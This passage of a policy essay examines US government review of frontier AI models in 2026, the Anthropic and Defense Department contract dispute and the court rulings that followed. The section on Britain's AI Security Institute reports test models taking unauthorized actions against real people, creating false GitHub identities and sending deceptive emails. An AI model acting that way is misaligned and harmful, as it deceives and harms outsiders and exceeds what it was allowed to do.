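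OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face break-in within about six weeks. The independent groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. They examined about 1,300 records of the AI agents' work and found that some 700 agents took part in the attack. Protect Democracy cites these reports to argue that safety research depends on prompt disclosure. OpenAI had time to repair its systems first and could choose what to reveal, so the reports do not prove that every government finding could be public. But engineers elsewhere now know how one set of safeguards failed, though they cannot tell whether the government tests for the same failure.

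The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also argues that the public should not have to rely entirely on faith in institutions. When a review is secret, the public has to take both the company and the officials who examined it on faith. Secrecy also makes Fiss's question about who may consent for others more pressing, because the people affected cannot learn that anyone made a choice for them.

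### Whether the scheme is a license in practice

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, described the scheme to Fortune as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Under a licensing regime, a business cannot legally act without a license, and officials can refuse to grant one. Executive Order 14409 gives officials no such power, so whether Thierer's description is accurate depends on what a developer expects to happen if it ignores the invitation.

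Developers had an alarming example of how the government could restrict their models. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both models worldwide. According to Protect Democracy, the department relied on a power over exports that it had never before used to control access to an AI model. The department later let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted all the controls on June 30. In late June, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to partners the government had approved.

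None of this happened under the framework, which officials had not finished. The Commerce Department could have used its export powers even if Trump had never signed the order. But a developer deciding whether to submit its next model would remember what happened in June, whatever the order promises about licensing. Ramkumar reports that executives have said bypassing the review would be risky, especially if someone later raised safety concerns.

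The 18-day suspension was shorter than a full 30-day review. A company might still prefer the review, because it can plan for a delay before release. A suspension cuts off customers who already rely on the model, and Anthropic could not know in advance how long this one would last.

Thierer's description is therefore plausible for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It does not fit developers of open models, who are exempt, or companies such as Meta and SpaceX, which may not have to take part. The best test would be if a developer released a covered model without a review. The scheme would look voluntary if officials did nothing, and like a license if they quickly imposed export controls. But outsiders do not know which models are covered, so they might not recognize such a release.

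If the scheme works as a license, it gives a company fewer protections than an ordinary license would. Before a federal agency suspends an ordinary license, it must usually give the holder written reasons and a chance to correct the problem. Congress exempted export controls from most of these procedural protections, including the usual court review. A company that considered a decision unfair could do little to appeal it, and would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

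Companies may mind government review less than critics expect. It can reassure customers, and a developer that took part could cite it to Congress after an accident. Companies may cooperate for these benefits rather than because of a threat. The public evidence so far fits either explanation, but the framework's terms would help show which is right. For example, if a developer can withdraw its model halfway through a review and release it without consequences, the threat matters less.

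Some critics want Congress to replace the scheme. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier AI. She told Fortune that such work belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". A statute could still protect the benchmarks, but legislators would have to vote in public on who reviews a model and what happens when one fails.

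### Who directs the testers

Secrecy is easier to accept if the testers have no stake in the result. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that the White House had recently begun to involve itself in the work of CAISI, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Officials at the center had been told to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) added that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

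CAISI's leadership had been unsettled for months. Chris Fall was its director when it announced its new agreements in May. Axios reported that he had recently replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee. Officials reportedly pushed Burns out after four days.

The commerce secretary can give the center orders, so it was never independent in the way a court is. Some contact with the White House is also normal, because the president's staff coordinate national security policy. But the White House also negotiates with the companies whose models the center tests. An official who wants a good relationship with one developer, or is angry with another, could influence how the center describes a risk. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accuses the administration of having already retaliated against AI companies and argues that Americans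 should not trust it blindly.

Informal reporting makes such influence hard to detect because it may leave few records for Congress or a journalist to request. Published results would provide some protection, but the center stopped publishing at about the time this protection became more important. If the center described its methods and findings, other researchers could notice when a conclusion did not follow from the evidence, even if they never learned who had spoken to whom.

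### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, has tested frontier models since 2023. No statute forces companies to cooperate with it, so it depends on developers' goodwill, much as the American center does. In 2024 Politico reported that several companies had not given the institute access before release, although they had promised to.

The institute has nevertheless published a good deal. Its first results, in May 2024, covered five models and identified them by color instead of name. This compromise let the public see what leading models could do without embarrassing a particular company. The institute later named models in joint reports with the Americans. It has also released its testing software, Inspect, so that other researchers can use and criticize its methods. The British government has published its memoranda of understanding with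 Anthropic and OpenAI, but these describe general cooperation, not the details of testing.

In the summer of 2026 the institute disclosed a failure in its July cybersecurity tests. Two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to Nolan. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards.

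The institute named both models and began building new controls. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes a replay of the test with Mythos 5. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Developers could learn from that result, and members of Parliament could ask why the institute had connected the models to the internet.

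This example weakens the claim that developers will cooperate only with a government that keeps quiet. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access, and it published findings that made their products look dangerous. But this is only one case, and the institute could hardly have hidden an incident that affected people outside the test. Britain also has less power over these companies than the United States, where they are based, so they may have less to fear from what British testers find.

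The British institute chooses what to release, and outsiders do not know what it has left out, so its record does not show that a government can publish everything. It has published voluntarily, under no duty that a court could enforce, and a future minister could end the practice as quietly as the American center stopped publishing.

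## Who decides what a military AI contract means

A testing agreement lets officials learn what a model can do, but a contract to supply one to the military may also limit how they use it. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, broke with Anthropic over two such limits, which barred the use of Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that act without human control. They disagreed about whether a supplier may hold a government to limits that the law does not require.

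### How the dispute began

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After 18 months of vetting, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance even though the policy already contained the two prohibitions.

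That autumn the department wanted to offer Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier in a memo that gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that the memo also favored models "free from usage policy constraints". That phrase could cover a model's built-in refusals as well as the wording of a contract.

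Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept, although the memo's deadline was more than four months away. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defense work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law for directing industry, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The department was thus prepared to treat Claude as a danger to national security or as essential to it, depending on which threat it carried out.

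Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. That night OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply models for classified work. It said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to other laboratories, and it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

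OpenAI changed its agreement within days. Some users boycotted the company, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. On March 2 Sam Altman announced stricter terms on surveillance and admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is some evidence for Marchant's view that reputation can enforce rules without a regulator. But critics could react only to the clauses OpenAI chose to publish, and no official body reviewed the change.

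Anthropic and the department kept negotiating. On March 2 Emil Michael, an under secretary, signed a four-page memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable risk, and Hegseth formally approved the designation the next day. On the morning of March 4 Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The two companies' terms

OpenAI has published the main clauses of its contract, but not the whole text, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The table compares these clauses with the terms Anthropic insisted on.

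| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Who interprets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Any use the policy does not prohibit | "All lawful purposes" | With OpenAI's terms, the department decides first what is lawful |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | Anthropic's limit does not depend on the department's view of the law; OpenAI's may |
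| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | A model may not independently direct such weapons where law or department policy requires human control | With OpenAI's terms, the department, which also writes the policy |
| Later changes in the law | The prohibitions stay the same | OpenAI says the current laws and policies still apply | Unclear without the full contract |
| Technical control | None over a model already in use | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own filters | OpenAI, unless the contract lets the department overrule it |

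OpenAI's original surveillance clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, explained that the clause did not prevent the department from using personal data bought from brokers. The amendment covers such data. It also says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", but begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws".

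Those opening words have two possible meanings, and a court could reasonably choose either. They may simply mean that the ban is consistent with existing law. They may also limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, in which case the ban adds almost nothing. Tillipman leans toward the second reading because the rest of the contract defines its limits by reference to laws and policies that the government interprets. But the ban names purchased data, which favors the first reading. Federal agencies have bought Americans' data without a warrant and argued that this was legal, so naming purchased data would have little purpose if the ban covered only illegal conduct.

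The word "intentionally" creates a different gap. Suppose an analyst asks the model to trace a foreign arms dealer's contacts using location data bought from a broker, and the answer includes the movements of 300 Americans who stayed at the same hotels. OpenAI might regard this as domestic surveillance, while the department could reply that the analyst meant to track only the dealer. Amodei had warned officials in an email that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Tillipman thinks the contract could close the gap by defining surveillance to include such foreseeable results, or by requiring special procedures whenever they occur.

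The amendment came with an assurance that the National Security Agency and the department's other intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services. OpenAI says on its website that supplying them would require "a new agreement". Altman's post, which Townhall reproduced, called it "a follow-on modification to our contract". The difference could matter because outsiders are less likely to notice a change to an existing contract than a new one.

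OpenAI's published principle on weapons is broader than the clause in its contract. The company says that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only where law or policy requires human control. If the department decided that a certain weapon did not need a human controller, the clause might no longer apply. OpenAI answers that the contract preserves the policies in force when it signed, and the clause does cite a dated version of the main directive on autonomous weapons. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to run the model on board, which its cloud-only arrangement rules out. That restriction is less reassuring for a weapon that stays connected to a data center than for a drone that has lost its radio link.

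Anthropic's wording was stricter, but the company had no technical means of enforcing it. The California court found that Anthropic's restrictions for the military were "purely contractual". The company could not see the department's requests to Claude, or alter or switch off a model the department had installed. OpenAI accepted looser wording and kept more control over the system. Its engineers can update the filters and check for forbidden uses, and some of its staff have security clearances.

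OpenAI therefore has some basis for claiming that its agreement protects the public better than Anthropic's did. But if one of its filters blocks a request that the department considers lawful, the published clauses do not settle whether the company's "full discretion" over its filters outweighs the department's right to all lawful uses. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to tolerate the filters.

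### What a contract can enforce

Tillipman's main objection to regulation by contract is that even a perfectly drafted agreement binds only the parties that signed it. Anthropic's refusal therefore placed no limit on what the military could do with another company's model. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

Remedies are also weak. Under a standard federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and seek compensation later. If the military had used a model to monitor Americans for six months, paying the supplier two years later would not help the people who were monitored. Reports suggest that most recent AI deals are other transaction agreements, which may lack even these procedures. OpenAI did not say which kind of contract it had signed.

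A supplier can threaten to cancel its contract, and OpenAI says it could cancel if the government broke the terms. But by then the forbidden use would already have happened. The government may also refuse to give up a system it relies on. *The Washington Post* reported that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until they had a replacement.

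The terms that matter may be in the developer's contract with another company rather than its contract with the government. The military uses Claude on classified networks through Maven, a targeting system made by the data company Palantir, so Anthropic's rights there depend partly on its contract with Palantir.

The only known disagreement over the meaning of Anthropic's terms arose from this arrangement. On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the press reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the capture. The records before the California court do not show whether the executive who asked was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the work. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection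 to the use, and there is no evidence that anyone at the company tried to stop it.

Michael nevertheless cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software during an operation. He also wrote that the contract with Palantir "clearly permitted" the use. A private conversation had apparently settled what the contract meant, without a judge or other neutral person. Anthropic's question then became part of the case against it. Other suppliers now have a reason to avoid such questions, although a company that never asks how the military uses its model cannot enforce any limits.

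### Who should decide

The government's argument starts from democracy. Voters choose a president, who appoints the defense secretary, and Congress writes the laws both must follow, but nobody elected Amodei or Altman. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would "hold any veto power" over the department. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. Michael said Anthropic had once offered to let officials call for permission when they needed an exception to its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander who needed an exception urgently would have had to get a company executive's approval first.

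In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a moderate version of this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that judges may review national security decisions, and that a company may criticize the government or refuse to do business with it. But he objects to a company supplying an essential system while keeping control over its lawful uses.

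The argument is strongest when the law is clear and the public knows what the military is doing. With surveillance, often neither is true. The National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years, under a legal interpretation that few people outside the government knew about. Voters learned of the program from a leak in 2013, and a federal appeals court ruled two years later that Congress had never authorized it. A contract allowing all lawful uses would have offered little protection while the program was secret, because the officials running it believed it was lawful.

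Amodei acknowledged that decisions about military operations belonged to the department, not to Anthropic, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that surveillance law predates systems that can combine scattered data about millions of people. Companies in other dangerous industries restrict the use of their products for similar reasons. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, gives the examples of aerospace and of robot makers that have pledged not to arm general-purpose robots.

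Anthropic knows more than the department about how Claude fails, which makes its reliability argument persuasive. That argument should weaken as the models improve, since the department could test them. But the company added that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and no test could resolve that objection. A supplier with different values could refuse to support operations that most voters want. The protection a company's refusal provides is also fragile, because a new chief executive or a company short of money might accept the terms Amodei rejected.

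These two positions conflict less than the public quarrel suggested. The government can decide what it needs, Anthropic can decide what it will sell, and if they disagree, the government can buy from someone else. Castro called the dispute a "procurement disagreement" that became troubling when officials threatened to use emergency powers. Anthropic's lawyer made the same argument at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On this view, the department did nothing wrong by refusing to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and the dispute was about the penalty it added.

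Castro and Tillipman think Congress should set the limits. Castro, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research group that takes corporate donations, wants statutes on military AI, detailed rules from the department on human control and auditing, and purchasing policies that follow them. A statute would bind the military whichever company supplied the model, so a competitor could not win a contract by offering to ignore it. Members of Congress would also have to defend their votes.

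Congress might permit some uses that Anthropic opposes, but Anthropic could still decline to sell. Even under a statute, officials would be the first to decide what words such as "domestic surveillance" mean, often in classified settings. But an inspector general or a congressional committee could question them about a statutory duty without being a party to any contract. Company safeguards could remain as a second line of defense, as Castro recommends.

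### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and each led to a different court. Anthropic went to a California trial court to challenge the designation made under a defense procurement law. Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole power to review designations under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

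Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27, 2026. She concluded that the department had punished the company for criticizing it, which the Constitution forbids. In his memorandum, Michael had complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government no longer argued that Anthropic had secret access to installed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It had also kept negotiating with Anthropic and later discussed using the company's powerful Mythos model, which Lin thought no one would do with a suspected saboteur.

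Lin also held that the designation did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Congress passed the law after foreign spies used a USB drive to infect classified networks, according to Lawfare. The department had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand, and Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Lin set the designation aside but noted that the department could choose another supplier.

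The government told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic's court win did not affect the second designation, because the two were "distinct agency actions" (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). The court agreed and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)).

Much depended on the wording of the 2018 law, which refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. It covers anyone who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave "manipulate" and "deny" neutral dictionary meanings. To manipulate a product is to arrange or control it skillfully, and to deny a use is to decline to allow it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading the company can be a supply-chain risk. Katsas wrote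 that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so this holds even if the company's intentions are good.

The two courts also drew different conclusions from similar technical facts. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot alter a model once the military has installed it. Katsas replied that the military will need new versions, and that Anthropic can train new restrictions into each one. He is right, but every company that trains AI models can do the same. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version of Claude before anyone uses it, and Lin found nothing in the government's records to explain why those tests would miss a problem. The majority was more willing to defer to the department on such questions.

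The judges disagreed about whether the department had excluded Anthropic because of its speech. The majority found that the reason was Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not its public support for AI regulation. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had argued in March that refusing to allow a use of a product is not in itself speech, even when the refusal is principled, but added that this is less certain for a language model, which is partly built out of written expression. Michael's memorandum mentions both Anthropic's contract terms and its statements to the press, so it gives each court some support. When officials have mixed motives, judges usually ask whether the officials would have done the same thing without the improper one. The department might well have dropped Anthropic as a supplier anyway. A disagreement over terms seems less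 likely to have led by itself to a ban on all of the company's business with military contractors, but that ban was before Lin, not the D.C. Circuit.

The majority also excused the department for giving Anthropic no warning. Officials had sent their evidence on March 19 and considered the company's reply, so an earlier hearing would probably have changed nothing. Anthropic may fairly object that persuading officials to reverse a public decision is harder than persuading them not to make it.

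Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She did not think the law covered a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's statements about the law also support a narrower meaning than the dictionary's.

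Henderson warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and being labeled a threat. This is plausible for OpenAI, because its filters can block a military request and its engineers can change them at any time. That gives it more control over a working system than Anthropic had, and under the majority's definition, the department could call that control a supply-chain risk too. OpenAI's main protection is that it has agreed to all lawful uses and stayed on good terms with the department.

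On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The government was also expected to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

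### What the courts did not decide

The rulings concern the government's power over its suppliers. For now, the department may exclude a company under the 2018 law for openly keeping restrictions that officials consider a security risk. The D.C. Circuit's ruling has much more force than Lin's because every challenge to a designation under the 2018 law must go to that court. Its reading of the law will apply nationwide unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

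Neither court decided whether the military may use AI to analyze bulk data about Americans, how much human control a weapon needs, or what OpenAI's contract means. The appeals ruling may still influence the answers by changing what suppliers are willing to demand. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company negotiating with the department must now consider that a refusal could cost it far more than the contract under discussion. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, calls the result "potentially coercive" in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

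The lawsuits made the negotiations public. Anyone can now read what Amodei and Michael wrote to each other, what Hegseth threatened and how short the official justification was. Judges tested the government's claims against that record and published their reasons, including a dissent that the full court or Congress may yet adopt. Nobody has tested OpenAI's agreement this way, and outsiders still depend on the clauses the company chose to publish.

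It is hard to see who would bring a case about the permitted uses themselves. OpenAI could sue over a breach, but it would be suing an important customer, probably over classified facts. People the military had monitored would first have to find out about it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who sued could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. A person whose name appeared in the hypothetical analyst's search for an arms dealer would face the same obstacle, and could not rely on OpenAI's contract because they would not be a party to it.
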